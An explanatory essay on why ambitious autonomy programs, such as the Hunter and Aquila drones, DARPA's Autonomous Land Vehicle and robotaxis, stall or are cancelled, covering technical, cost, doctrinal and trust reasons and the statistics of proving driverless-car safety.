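# Why ambitious autonomy programs stall or get cancelled before deployment

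## What counts as an autonomy program, a cancellation and a deployment

An autonomy program is a funded effort, with a sponsor and a goal, to field a machine that does a task with little or no moment-to-moment human control. Over the past half century, governments and companies have paid for many, including reconnaissance drones, robotic trucks, pilotless carrier aircraft, highways that steer cars, robots to service satellites and driverless taxis. Sponsors ended a good number of these programs before the machine entered regular service, some after spending more than a billion dollars, though it is sometimes unclear whether the program failed. The usual explanations for ending a program are technical trouble, cost, a poor fit with the organization's missions (its doctrine) and lack of trust, and people who worked on the same program often disagree about which one applies.

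### The Hunter drone

The US Army's Hunter, a propeller-driven reconnaissance aircraft that a crew flies from the ground, is one such case. The US Department of Defense began the program in 1988 to give army corps and naval task forces live video from up to 200 kilometers away. At long range, a second Hunter flies closer to the crew and relays the video. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Rodrigues, 1997), testimony to Congress by an official of its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that the Pentagon planned to buy 50 systems of eight aircraft each for about $1.2 billion. In a 1992 user test, Hunter completed only 4 of 11 relay flights, and one system with its vehicles and spare parts needed far more transport planes than the specification allowed. The Pentagon still ordered seven systems for $171 million in early 1993. Deliveries began in May 1994, but acceptance tests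 revealed new faults in the software, data link and engines, and a series of crashes grounded the fleet for months. The program's expected cost had reached $2.1 billion by the time the Pentagon let the contract expire in January 1996.

GAO reported in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1999) that about $700 million had been spent on Hunter, one of at least nine drone programs the Pentagon had cancelled since the Vietnam War. By then, some of the seven Hunter systems were being used in operations in Yugoslavia, while others were used for tests and training or kept in storage.

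The Army was flying the Hunter drone in a war after cancelling it. Bill Smithson, who worked on Hunter from its early years, told Hawkins (2011) in *Pioneer platform soars to battlefield success* that investigators traced the 1995 crashes to a change the manufacturer had made in the wing controls, and that the team fixed it. After that, he said, "all we could do was field and train". The Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office's *UAV Annual Report* for 1996 lists one system flying at Fort Hood in Texas, some equipment at a training center in Arizona and a test laboratory in Alabama, and the rest in storage. From February to September 1996, the aircraft logged more than 1,050 hours without a hardware or software failure. The office oversaw the Pentagon's drone budget and had a strong incentive to report good news, but the later record supports its account.

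The Army put Hunter to use in Kosovo in 1999. Hunter's relay mode, which had failed most of its test flights in 1992, suited mountainous country, where hills block a direct radio link. *Soldiers bid farewell to Army's oldest unmanned aircraft* (Conrad, 2015) reports four deployments to the Balkans by 2002, service in Iraq from the start of the 2003 war, and more than 110,000 flight hours by the end of 2011. Hunter still had no budget line as a regular Army program in 2011. It made its last flight at Fort Hood in December 2015, and the Army passed the aircraft to contractor crews overseas. Hawkins and Conrad both wrote for the Army about ceremonies in Hunter's honor, so their praise is weak evidence, but GAO had already reported the Yugoslav operations independently.

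Whether this was a failure to deploy depends on the definition.

| Term | Meaning | Hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a machine can do, whoever builds it. It can outlive the program that first pursued it | Relayed video, unreliable in 1992, in use over Kosovo in 1999 |
| Stall | A program still has money, but its date for entering service keeps moving back | 1995, with the fleet on the ground |
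| Cancellation | A sponsor's decision to end a program before it reaches its stated goal | Yes, in January 1996, at 7 systems of 50 |
| Absorption | A program ends, and its people or technology move into a less ambitious one | In part, from 1996 to 1999, as a small training and trials effort |
| Deployment | Regular use by the intended users outside tests | Army, yes, from 1999. Navy and Marine Corps, no |
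| Deployment at scale | Deployment past a threshold fixed in advance, such as a share of trips, tasks or units | No, if the threshold is half the planned 50 |

The answer in the last row depends on how the share is measured. In March 1995 GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1995) gave the planned split as 24 systems for the Army, 18 for the Navy, 5 for the Marines and 3 for training. Seven systems are 14 percent of the whole plan and 29 percent of the Army's part of it. But Smithson recalled that Hunter was the only drone the Army had in 1999, which would put its share of Army drone flights over Kosovo close to 100 percent. The definition requires setting the threshold in advance because anyone who picks it after seeing the outcome can get whichever answer suits them.

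A program can also end without an announced cancellation, as another drone, the Maneuver, did. In the same 1996 report, the Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office recorded that the Pentagon had "reconstituted" it as a new project called Outrider, which carried on part of its purpose. This was not quite an absorption either, since Outrider had to cover Hunter's 200 kilometers as well as the shorter range of its original design.

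The most important distinction is between a program and the capability it was meant to deliver. The Army cancelled its corps-level drone program in February 1996 but had such a drone in action in 1999, using hardware the cancelled program had already paid for.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

A person flew Hunter by remote control, so its place in a history of autonomy needs explaining. Under remote control, a human makes the decisions from a distance. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* distinguishes automatic systems from autonomous ones. An automatic system follows a preset path and corrects small deviations, as an autopilot does when it holds a heading in gusty wind. An autonomous system is given a goal and chooses its own behavior to reach it, including in situations its designers did not foresee. The roadmap also defines four levels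 of autonomy, in which a human operates the machine, delegates functions to it, supervises it, or only sets its goals.

These labels fit single functions better than whole vehicles. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, defined autonomy as a capability that enables "a particular action of a system" to be automatic or self-governing (quoted in Bornstein, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, 2015). One aircraft can therefore have functions at several levels of autonomy. In 2011, according to the Pentagon, a human made every decision to fire from an armed drone, while some defensive weapons on American ships had run for decades in modes where a human only supervised.

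A strict definition of an autonomy program would exclude a drone that a pilot steers throughout. The record still includes remotely piloted drones because their sponsors were trying to take people out of the vehicle, and many of the designs combined remote control with a good deal of automation. Aquila, an Army drone whose program ended in 1987, was meant to fly on autopilot. DarkStar, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, made its first flight in March 1996 with no one steering and crashed on its second. Drone programs also met obstacles that had little to do with whether a person was steering, such as unreliable data links, officers who did not want the aircraft, and rivals for the same money. GAO followed these programs for years, so their cancellations are among the best documented.

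Hunter's history provides almost no evidence about whether a machine can decide well enough by itself, because a human supplied the judgment. Drones like Hunter deserve more weight as evidence on cost, doctrine and trust.

Road vehicles have their own scale, set out by the engineering body SAE International in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 4, which robotaxi companies aim for, the system does all the driving within a limited set of conditions and, if something fails, brings the car to a safe state without help from a person. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, and they may include limits on streets, speeds, weather or hours.

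Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the Level 4 definition for decades, because a fixed course behind barriers is an easy domain, so any date given for the arrival of driverless vehicles is meaningful only if it specifies the domain. The level also reflects the manufacturer's intent rather than a test result. A prototype with a safety driver behind the wheel counts as Level 4 if its maker designs it to be Level 4, so the label indicates the program's goal but not whether the vehicle has reached it. SAE's committee advises against the word "unmanned" because it could describe either a car that drives itself or one with a remote driver.

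### The steps to regular use

An American military system normally starts as a prototype, built to show that the idea works. Soldiers or sailors then use the system in realistic conditions in an operational test. Low-rate initial production supplies a first small batch, partly to provide machines for more testing. At initial operational capability, the first unit has the equipment, trained people and support to use the system on real missions. These steps can overlap. Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major program may not move past low-rate production until it has completed its initial operational test, so the first batch often exists before that test is over. In July 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced a reorganization of the offices in charge of this process, giving authority and resources to executives for each mission area, but the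 cases in the historical record went through the older arrangement.

Hunter entered low-rate production after doing poorly in its user test, and it was used in war although it never moved beyond that stage. The Pentagon sent prototypes of the Predator drone to the Balkans in 1995 as part of a demonstration, before it had committed to buying any. According to the Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office, their video showed that heavy weapons were not leaving the area around Sarajevo, and NATO commanders relied on it when they decided to resume bombing. By the definition above, the 1995 flights were still a test despite their serious consequences. Predator's deployment is better dated from September 1996, when an Air Force squadron took over the aircraft, though there is a case for an earlier date.

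For robotaxis, a regulator controls the steps, rather than the buyer. In California, which has the best-known system, a company first needs a permit to test on public roads with a safety driver, then a second permit to test with nobody at the wheel. Further permissions allow it to carry paying passengers without a driver, and after that it expands to more streets, longer hours and other cities. These steps correspond loosely to the military sequence. Testing with a safety driver resembles the prototype stage, driverless testing the operational test, the first paid service initial operational capability, and expansion full production. Deployment does not protect a program from cancellation, and a company can move back to an earlier step. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, lost its driverless permits in 2023 after it had begun charging fares.

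### Four kinds of reason

A technical reason is that the machine cannot do the task reliably enough, or that nobody can show that it can. A cost reason is that the sponsor judges the result not worth the money, often because something cheaper will do. A doctrinal reason is that the machine does not fit the missions of the organization that would use it, or how that organization carries them out, even if the machine works. A trust reason is that regulators, operators or the public do not trust the machine or the people behind it, whatever its measured performance.

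Official explanations tend to name one of these, which can be misleading. The Pentagon's Medium Range drone was a jet meant to fly ahead of strike aircraft. The estimated cost of its camera package rose from $164 million to $346 million, and the package turned out to be too big for the space inside the aircraft. Rodrigues told Congress that the Air Force ended the camera contract in June 1993 for technical reasons, and that the Pentagon ended the whole program that October for "affordability reasons". But the engineering trouble had caused much of the expense.

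Hunter is harder to classify because its technical and doctrinal problems overlapped. Shortly before the cancellation, Rear Admiral Bart Strong, who headed the joint office responsible for the drone, told FlightGlobal that its main problem was the accident rate; it had crashed 20 times. Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, gave the crashes only "some weight". He said the fundamental trouble lay in "organisational and requirements issues", Flight International reported. In a follow-up note to its March 1995 report, GAO recorded that the Pentagon had cited the problems GAO first identified. The 1995 report had covered logistics and performance as well as whether one drone could serve several services.

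The Navy's objections show how the two kinds of reason can mix. In December 1995 GAO published another report, *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1995), on the version of Hunter meant for amphibious assault ships. The helicopters and Harrier jets on those ships take off and land vertically. Hunter could not, so for each cycle of flights the crew would have had to clear the back half of the deck and put up a barrier to protect the parked aircraft, which took about an hour. Fleet representatives told the auditors that Hunter would be inadequate for ships even if it met all its performance requirements. By the definitions above, that is a doctrinal reason, because a Hunter that met its specification would still not have fitted the way the ships worked. But the obstacle was a physical property of the aircraft, and a drone that could take off and land vertically would have avoided much of the problem.

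If the crashes had ended the program, repairing the wing controls should have helped. Hunter flew again in February 1996, within weeks of the decision to let the contract lapse, and flew well, but the Pentagon did not reopen production. The aircraft came back because there was a mission for it. This favors Kaminski's explanation over Strong's, though the repair may have come too late to be a fair test of Strong's.

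Cost was also a factor. Kaminski wanted a smaller drone at $350,000 per aircraft, a price that some contractors thought difficult or impossible to reach. In its demonstration, that drone, Outrider, could work at 200 kilometers for only two hours, against a goal of three to four, and the Pentagon told the Army to hold an open competition for a tactical drone instead. When the Kosovo war began, the Army still had Hunter and no successor to it.

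## Immature parts and growing requirements

Before Hunter, the Army spent eight years and more than $1 billion on a smaller drone called Aquila, but never got it into service. The program was cancelled because the Army committed to building the aircraft before some of its parts existed, and then added requirements.

### Aquila

In 1974 the Army began experimenting with a simple idea, a small pilotless aircraft that carried a television camera over the next hill to show artillery units what was there. Early trials proved that this could work, but GAO's *Status Of The Remotely Piloted Aircraft Programs* (1977) blames design and procedural difficulties for rising costs and delays. The Army made its main commitment two years later, in August 1979, when it awarded the contract for full-scale development to Lockheed, the only bidder. It planned to spend $123 million on 43 months of development,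 then $440 million on 780 aircraft.

By then the plan went well beyond a look over the hill. Aquila had to carry a laser that could guide artillery shells onto a target, a radio link that could withstand enemy jamming, and a sensor for day and night. The Army also wanted it light enough for four soldiers to carry. GAO later found that neither a jam-resistant link of the necessary size nor the day-night sensor with its laser existed when the Army signed the contract. (GAO's accounts differ on night vision. Its reports from the 1980s treat it as an addition made in 1982.)

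These demands conflicted. The Army set a ceiling of 242 pounds for the whole aircraft. According to GAO's *Results Of Forthcoming Critical Tests Are Needed To Confirm Army Remotely Piloted* (1984), the radio link had grown from 16 pounds to 24 and the camera and laser package from 45 to 61, bringing the aircraft to nearly 260. The contract for the link had risen from $15 million to $90 million, largely because the electronics were so hard to shrink. The link still fell short of its jamming specification, and officials were considering lowering the specification to match. Using the link also degraded the video, which operators needed to find targets. Resistance to jamming generally uses transmission capacity, leaving less for video. A larger aircraft would have eased the weight problem, but four soldiers could not have carried it. A simpler link would have given better video but been easier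 to jam.

In 1983 the Army decided to launch and recover Aquila from rear areas, where nobody needed to pick up the aircraft and move it in a hurry. That removed the reason for one of its design limits, but GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1986) reports that the Army left the weight and recovery requirements unchanged. The longer trip to the front also used up much of Aquila's three-hour endurance, and an Army review team estimated that it would have only one hour over the target area. Other available drones could fly for up to nine hours and carry 150 pounds of equipment, against Aquila's 60. When the Army compared them in 1984, it concluded that an alternative would cost $105 million more to develop and arrive two years later. GAO corrected those figures to $99 million and one year, which still favored Aquila on both points, but the comparison left out production and operating costs.

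The list of missions was also growing. The Army screened about 80 suggested extra uses, and its favorites included relaying messages and jamming enemy radios. By 1984 its cost estimate included about $450 million for research on such additions. That December, senior officials removed the future missions from the program after accepting that the aircraft was too small for them.

Aquila first flew with all its main parts together in December 1983, more than four years into development. An electrical failure cut the flight short, and the second flight ended in a crash. After more crashes in 1985, the Army suspended testing, moved the program to a different command and appointed its seventh manager in eight years.

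The decisive test ran at Fort Hood, Texas, from November 1986 to March 1987, and GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987) reports the results for each step. The passing marks and results below are for a mission in which Aquila had to find a stationary group of vehicles and correct ordinary artillery fire onto it.

| Step | Passing mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch within an hour of the order | 80% | 34% |
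| Complete the flight and land in the recovery net | 70% | 84% |
| Detect, recognize and locate the target | 30% | 12% |
| Correct the artillery fire | 85% | 39% |

The Army's test agency argued for looser counting, which would have raised the launch figure to about 50 percent and the artillery figure to 78. Even with looser counting, the passing marks themselves were a problem. If the four steps are independent, an Aquila that just met the requirement for each would have completed all four on about 14 percent of missions (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.85). For other missions and targets the figure ranged from 9 to 24 percent, and the Army had not worked out whether that would be good enough in battle. The actual aircraft met all its mission requirements on 7 of 105 flights.

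Most of the late launches came from hardware and software faults, and GAO pointed out that practice would not fix a faulty launcher. The Pentagon thought GAO's assessment was too harsh and blamed most of the problems on soldiers who did not yet know how to use the system. Lack of training probably contributed, since test officials believed that more methodical searching would have found more targets.

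The missions that the Army kept adding do not appear to explain the failure. The additions of 1982 and 1983 took time and money, but the aircraft tested at Fort Hood carried only a daytime camera and none of the extra equipment. The flights failed because of the launcher, the camera and the secure link, which belonged to the basic system. Rodrigues, testifying for GAO in 1997, put part of the blame on added requirements such as precision targeting. That holds if the starting point is the simple camera aircraft of 1974, but the laser was already in the plan by 1979. It was also one of the parts that worked in the test, where 10 of the 12 guided shells aimed at stationary targets hit.

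Congress withdrew its support, and the Army gave up the program in 1987. The planned number of aircraft had fallen from 780 to 376, while the estimated total cost had risen from $563 million to $2 billion. This raised the estimated cost per aircraft, including development, from $0.7 million to about $5.4 million.

### Parts that work separately

The Medium Range drone's camera package was too big for the aircraft, and the program had a coordination problem. The Navy was responsible for the aircraft and the Air Force for the package, which also had to go into two crewed jets, the F-16 and the F/A-18.

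In 1991 GAO traced the misfit to the video recorder. In September 1988 the Air Force's specification described it as a single box weighing 60 pounds. Teledyne Ryan, which went on to win the aircraft contract, agreed to lengthen its payload bay by 20 inches so that everything would fit. Then, in May 1989, the Air Force approved a new design that split the recorder into two boxes, which were lighter individually but took up more room together. It made the change because of a military standard under which nobody should have to lift more than 37 pounds, although the new boxes, at 41 and 38.5 pounds, still exceeded that limit. The Air Force discussed the change with a Navy official who dealt with the crewed aircraft, but it did not consult the drone office, which learned of the change four weeks after signing the contract with Teledyne Ryan.

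The Pentagon admitted the poor coordination but replied that the program would have needed restructuring anyway. The drone had other, similar faults. Its camera package relied on the aircraft for cooling. One computer analysis predicted that the package would overheat after 12 minutes with the recorder and the transmitter both running, while a typical mission called for about 45 minutes of recording. The Pentagon thought overheating was unlikely. The control station was too large for the space available on an aircraft carrier. Together, the program manager's proposed remedies amounted to a vastly different aircraft.

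Parts that work separately may fail together in the same aircraft. On a test bench, a recorder has all the space, power and cooling it needs, and no transmitter beside it. In a small aircraft, it has to share these resources with other parts, and a change that helps one part can harm another. In *Options for Enhancing the Department of Defense's Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Programs*, a Congressional Budget Office paper, Labs and Christman (1998) list seven components of a drone system: the engine, sensors, software, communications link, data link, avionics and ground control equipment. They write that making one component work is "not too difficult" and that the major engineering challenge is making them all work together for much less than the price of a crewed aircraft.

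Buying existing parts does not remove this difficulty and can hide it. Hunter used mostly ready-made components, and a 1995 Pentagon review found that this had misled many people into thinking the system would need little development. Rodrigues similarly warned Congress against treating a drone's "availability" as "capability".

### Demonstration before commitment

In 1994 the Pentagon tried to start finding out whether a drone worked before committing to it, instead of afterward. GAO had warned in 1992, when the Pentagon was about to order its first Hunter drones, that once production begins, the wish to avoid interrupting it can outweigh later test results.

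The new process, called an Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration, starts with technology already proven in other systems. A contractor builds a few prototypes within two to four years, and a joint military command tests them in exercises or real operations. The Pentagon waits until after these trials to decide whether to buy the system in quantity, keep a few examples, send it back to the laboratory or drop it. The Predator drone went through this process and into production.

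The contractor for DarkStar, a stealthy drone, had to show that the aircraft was useful and that later copies could be built for $10 million each. The drone crashed on its second flight, and correcting the faults took a great deal of time and money. By December 1998 the Pentagon's projected price was $13.7 million per aircraft, and the drone was still aerodynamically unstable. The Pentagon ended the project in January 1999, before the demonstration was complete.

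Outrider reflects less well on the reform, because its requirements grew as Aquila's had. It was designed to let Army brigades see out to 50 kilometers, but just before its demonstration began in 1996 the Pentagon added requirements for Hunter's longer range and for flights from ships. The extra range required a bigger aircraft, and flying from ships required shielding against electromagnetic interference. By September 1997 GAO put the fueled weight at 578 pounds, up from a proposed 385, and a heavier aircraft needs more deck to take off and land. The Navy also wanted an engine that did not burn gasoline, which is a fire hazard aboard ship, and Pentagon researchers thought developing one small enough might cost $100 million.

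Pentagon officials acknowledged that the technology was also immature, but they still planned to order more Outriders in April 1998, before any realistic operational test. The Pentagon had bought Hunter the same way. GAO objected, and Congress removed the production money for that year. When the demonstration ended in 1998, Outrider had fallen short on range, needed two transport planes instead of one and had not attempted a flight from a ship. The Navy left the project, and the Pentagon declined to buy Outrider without an open competition. In its 1999 review, GAO credited the demonstration approach with this outcome. Congress deserves some of the credit too, since without its cut the Pentagon might have placed the first order on its original schedule.

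It is hard to call Outrider's end a cancellation, because its trial was meant to establish whether one aircraft could serve the Army, the Navy and the Marines, and it did. The trial lasted two years under a demonstration contract worth about $57 million, compared with eight years and a billion dollars for Aquila. DarkStar was cancelled, though the Pentagon had never promised to buy it. Its cancellation was not especially quick. The program lasted from 1994 to January 1999, while the Medium Range drone, under the old process, went from development contract to its end in a little over four years. The new process mainly let the Pentagon avoid committing to a production run.

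A cheap cancellation still left the people who needed the aircraft without one. The method can also spread only so far. Predator was low-risk because it was based on the Gnat 750, a drone that already existed thanks to the CIA, and someone has to pay for the first version of anything. GAO argued that sponsors should develop new technology separately, as the best commercial firms do, and start on a product only when the technology is ready. Many technology projects would still fail under that rule, but before anyone had planned a fleet around them.

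### What removing the pilot adds

Engineers who have worked on fighter jets or warships might find these problems familiar. Labs and Christman describe the troubles of the newer drones as "not atypical of acquisition programs", and much of the record supports them. A careless change to a recorder could upset any aircraft, and the Pentagon said that the needs of the crewed jets had driven this change. Rodrigues's first lesson for Congress was that a drone becomes harder to build as its sponsor asks more of it, which is true of almost any machine.

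His third lesson applies more specifically to drones. He told Congress that buying a drone means buying much more than an aircraft, including data links, ground stations, and launch and recovery equipment. Much of that equipment is needed because nobody is on board. A pilot can look out of the window, but Aquila's crew saw only what the camera sent over the radio link, and test officials compared the search for targets to looking through a soda straw. Operators detected 22 percent of stationary targets in the open and 10 percent of those under full camouflage. The conflict between a secure link and a clear picture also comes from moving the observer to the ground, since an observer in the cockpit can see without the link.

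Software or ground operators must also take over the pilot's other work. In Aquila, software did some of it, but the more than 1,100 modules exceeded the computers' memory until Lockheed expanded it. The people in the ground station did the rest, and the Army's own engineers thought their workload might exceed what humans can do. When the link dropped, operators often did not know where the aircraft was.

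Taking the crew out also leads people to expect something small and cheap, but much of the difficulty comes from the small size, which leaves no room for error. General Dennis Reimer, the Army's chief of staff, was puzzled by Outrider's difficulties and remarked, "It's not laser brain surgery." The Air Force kept developing its bulkier camera package for crewed aircraft, while the drone that was supposed to carry it needed a redesign.

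Another objection is that none of these problems was decisive, and the services did not want drones enough to solve them. Experts consulted for GAO's *DOD's Use of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Technology Offers Opportunities for Saving Lives* (1981) agreed that the technical limits could be overcome if real interest developed. Aquila partly tests this view. From 1982 the Army and the Pentagon backed it much more strongly, with money and a faster schedule, but it still failed at Fort Hood five years later. Interest alone was evidently not enough. The test is imperfect, though, because the Army had earlier cut the program's funding and stretched out its development, and some of that damage may have lasted.

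## Rare situations and the burden of proving safety

Aquila failed its most important test, but the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), a robot truck from the same decade, met the requirements of its formal demonstrations for three years. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, started the ALV program in 1984 and cancelled it anyway in April 1988.

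A good demonstration shows that a machine can do a task under the conditions its builders prepared for. It shows much less about conditions that come up once in a thousand or a million trips. When a car or an aircraft could kill people, somebody usually has to show that it is safe in those conditions too, and doing so can take longer than building the machine.

### A prepared road near Denver

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the ALV, a box ten feet high on eight wheels, with a color video camera in front and racks of computers inside. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's computing program, describes the first demonstration, in May 1985. The vehicle had to follow a nearly straight kilometer of paved road at the company's test site near Denver. Its software found the edges of the road in each picture, calculated the midpoints between them and steered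 along those points. The vehicle moved faster than its computers could process the pictures, so it had to estimate part of its path, and the rules allowed it to drive without vision for up to a quarter of the course. It covered 1,016 meters in just under 18 minutes, using vision for 870 meters.

The later demonstrations were harder. By November 1987 the ALV had a laser scanner as well as the camera. That month it averaged 14 kilometers per hour, reached 20 and steered around plastic trash cans in the road. That summer it had also crossed open country, using a digital map and its own sensors to pick a route around gullies and rock outcrops. According to Roland, no autonomous vehicle had done this before.

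Small changes in the scene could make the road-finding software fail. The same software performed differently from month to month, and sometimes from one test to the next. Heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the pavement, and in the fall the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the tarmac. Tree shadows and patches of fresh asphalt also caused trouble.

The University of Maryland supplied the road-following software, and each version worked on some roads and failed on others. The first worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. The second assumed flat ground and worked only there. The third handled hills but not curves. The fourth handled curves but ran too slowly on the ALV's computers. In 1991, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who were building a smaller vehicle with DARPA money, still thought that no single perception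 system could deal with every kind of road.

Audiences at the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) demonstrations saw little of what the vehicle could not handle. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) reports that when the ALV era ended, road following still required daylight, a dry road, clear edges and no abrupt curves. Off the road, the vehicle could reliably detect only obstacles at least two or three feet high, so the team chose routes that had no smaller ones. Even on those routes, it completed only about three quarters of its runs. The council warned that the speeds from these trials did not indicate how the vehicle would perform in unknown terrain.

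These weaknesses did not end the program directly. The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to review it. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the program "too much demo-driven", because Martin Marietta was putting much of its effort into finding existing techniques to get through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, at $3 million to $4 million a year, but few of them used it. The Army, the intended customer, had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* argues that the program would have had a much better chance of continuing if the Army had been excited by it. That is plausible, but the vehicle would still have needed dry roads and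 daylight.

Carnegie Mellon continued working on its own vehicles, and in 1995 two of its researchers traveled from Washington to San Diego with software steering for 98 percent of the way. The other 2 percent was more than 50 miles of the roughly 2,700-mile trip. The software failed, for example, at night on new asphalt in Kansas that had no stripes painted on it.

### How many clean miles count as proof

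Suppose a car has a fixed probability *p* of a fatal crash in each mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car is safer than this, a tester needs it to drive so many miles without a fatal crash that a car with probability *p* would have only a 5 percent chance of doing the same. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is very small, *n* is about 3/*p*.

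*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock at the policy research organization RAND, estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles instead.

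This only shows that the car is no worse than a human driver. Showing that it is better takes far more driving, because the tester must distinguish two similar rates. The last column of the table gives the miles needed for a car that really is 20 percent safer than human drivers to have an 80 percent chance of being shown safer with 95 percent confidence.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event to show the car is no worse | Miles to show a 20% safer car is safer |
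|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

For deaths, the test in the last column would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. If the car were only 5 percent safer, the test would require 215 billion miles of driving.

The calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. The safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini made this point in an exchange quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), though he thought the conclusion was right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. Companies change the software often, and it is debatable how much the old version's miles should count as evidence for the new one. The human benchmark has also fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock recommended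 adding other evidence, such as simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies, but they thought some uncertainty would remain.

The 12.5 years also depend on the size of the fleet. In 2016 nobody had 100 driverless cars, and Google's driverless cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. A thousand cars on the same schedule would need 15 months. But a company with a thousand driverless cars on public streets is already running a service, so most of the evidence about deaths arrives after regulators have had to decide whether to allow it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the dilemma. Letting imperfect cars onto the road early might make them improve sooner and save more lives overall, but public anger over a crash could stop the industry.

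Companies have responded by citing injuries and crashes, which happen often enough to measure. AutoTrader.ca's *Edge Cases Are the Final Frontier for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) called the safety record of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, exemplary so far, based on the company's own data from about 57 million miles. At the 2013 rates, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Average human drivers would have a better than even chance of causing none, so a record of no deaths would be weak evidence of safety. But they would also cause about 44 reported injuries, and if the robotaxis caused half as many, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

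The argument has two weak points. First, a company that chooses its own streets and weather should not compare itself with drivers who go everywhere. People also fail to report many crashes, which biases the comparison the other way by making human drivers look safer than they are. Second, inferring deaths from injuries assumes that a machine's bad crashes are in roughly the same proportion to its minor ones as a human's are. A car that never gets drunk or sleepy could avoid most ordinary collisions and still make a strange mistake that kills someone. In 2018, for example, the software in an Uber test car classified a pedestrian in turn as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, and the car struck and killed her.

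### Odd situations and the cost of each nine

An edge case is a rare situation that the system may not handle. Ed Olson, the chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. An engineer can teach a system about disco balls, but people might carry a great many other odd things.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. The car will then meet some odd situation about every 10,000 miles, which is less than a year's driving for many Americans. But a fleet has to drive about 10 million miles to meet any particular kind once. Most of the situations that could cause a crash will therefore appear in the test data once or not at all. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* objects to companies that use "edge case" as an excuse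 after an embarrassing incident, as if rarity made the problem unimportant.

One remedy is to restrict where the car goes and let a person help when it gets stuck. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* reported in August 2026 that Waymo and Tesla still kept to validated roads, and that Waymo relied on remote staff to advise its cars in difficult scenarios.

The remaining remedy is to keep improving the system. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, has made an influential claim about how much work that takes. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress is a "march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work. A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, at 99 percent it has two, and at 99.9 percent three. Karpathy had ridden around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car about a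 decade before. He remembered the drive as perfect and thought at the time that the product was close.

A car that makes one serious error every 100 miles has about a 90% chance of completing a ten-mile demonstration without one. Its reliability is 99% per mile, or two nines. American drivers have about eight nines per mile if only fatal errors count. If the car needs eight nines and each takes the same amount of work, its developers have done about a quarter of the work when the demonstration succeeds.

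The claim is in some ways encouraging, because if each nine takes equal work, steady effort will cut the error rate tenfold at regular intervals. But each nine takes ten times as much driving to prove as the one before. By the 3/*p* rule, showing two nines takes 300 failure-free miles, showing three takes 3,000 and showing eight takes 300 million. A company could build the eighth nine with no more work than the second and still need a million times as much driving to prove it.

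Karpathy offered no measurements, so his claim is best treated as an experienced engineer's rule of thumb. He guessed that his five years at Tesla had covered two or three nines of reliability. Patel objected that much of the decade had gone into teaching cars basic perception and common sense, which general AI models now supply from the start. Karpathy was not sure how much of that the models really supply.

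Starsky Robotics, founded in 2015, wanted trucks to drive themselves on highways while remote operators steered them through local streets. It raised about $21 million, fitted out three trucks and, as Gizmodo reported, once ran one for nine miles on a Florida highway with nobody aboard. It closed in 2020. *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (Crowe, 2020) quotes a blog post by the chief executive, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, explaining why. He had expected the quality of AI systems to improve exponentially, but said the industry was instead seeing "exponential increases in the cost to improve AI systems."

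This could describe the same curve as Karpathy's rule, though it sounds worse. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds nine percentage points, while going from 99 to 99.9 adds only 0.9. If both steps cost the same, each percentage point costs ten times as much in the second step, so a company that tracks its success rate will see its cost per point rise steeply.

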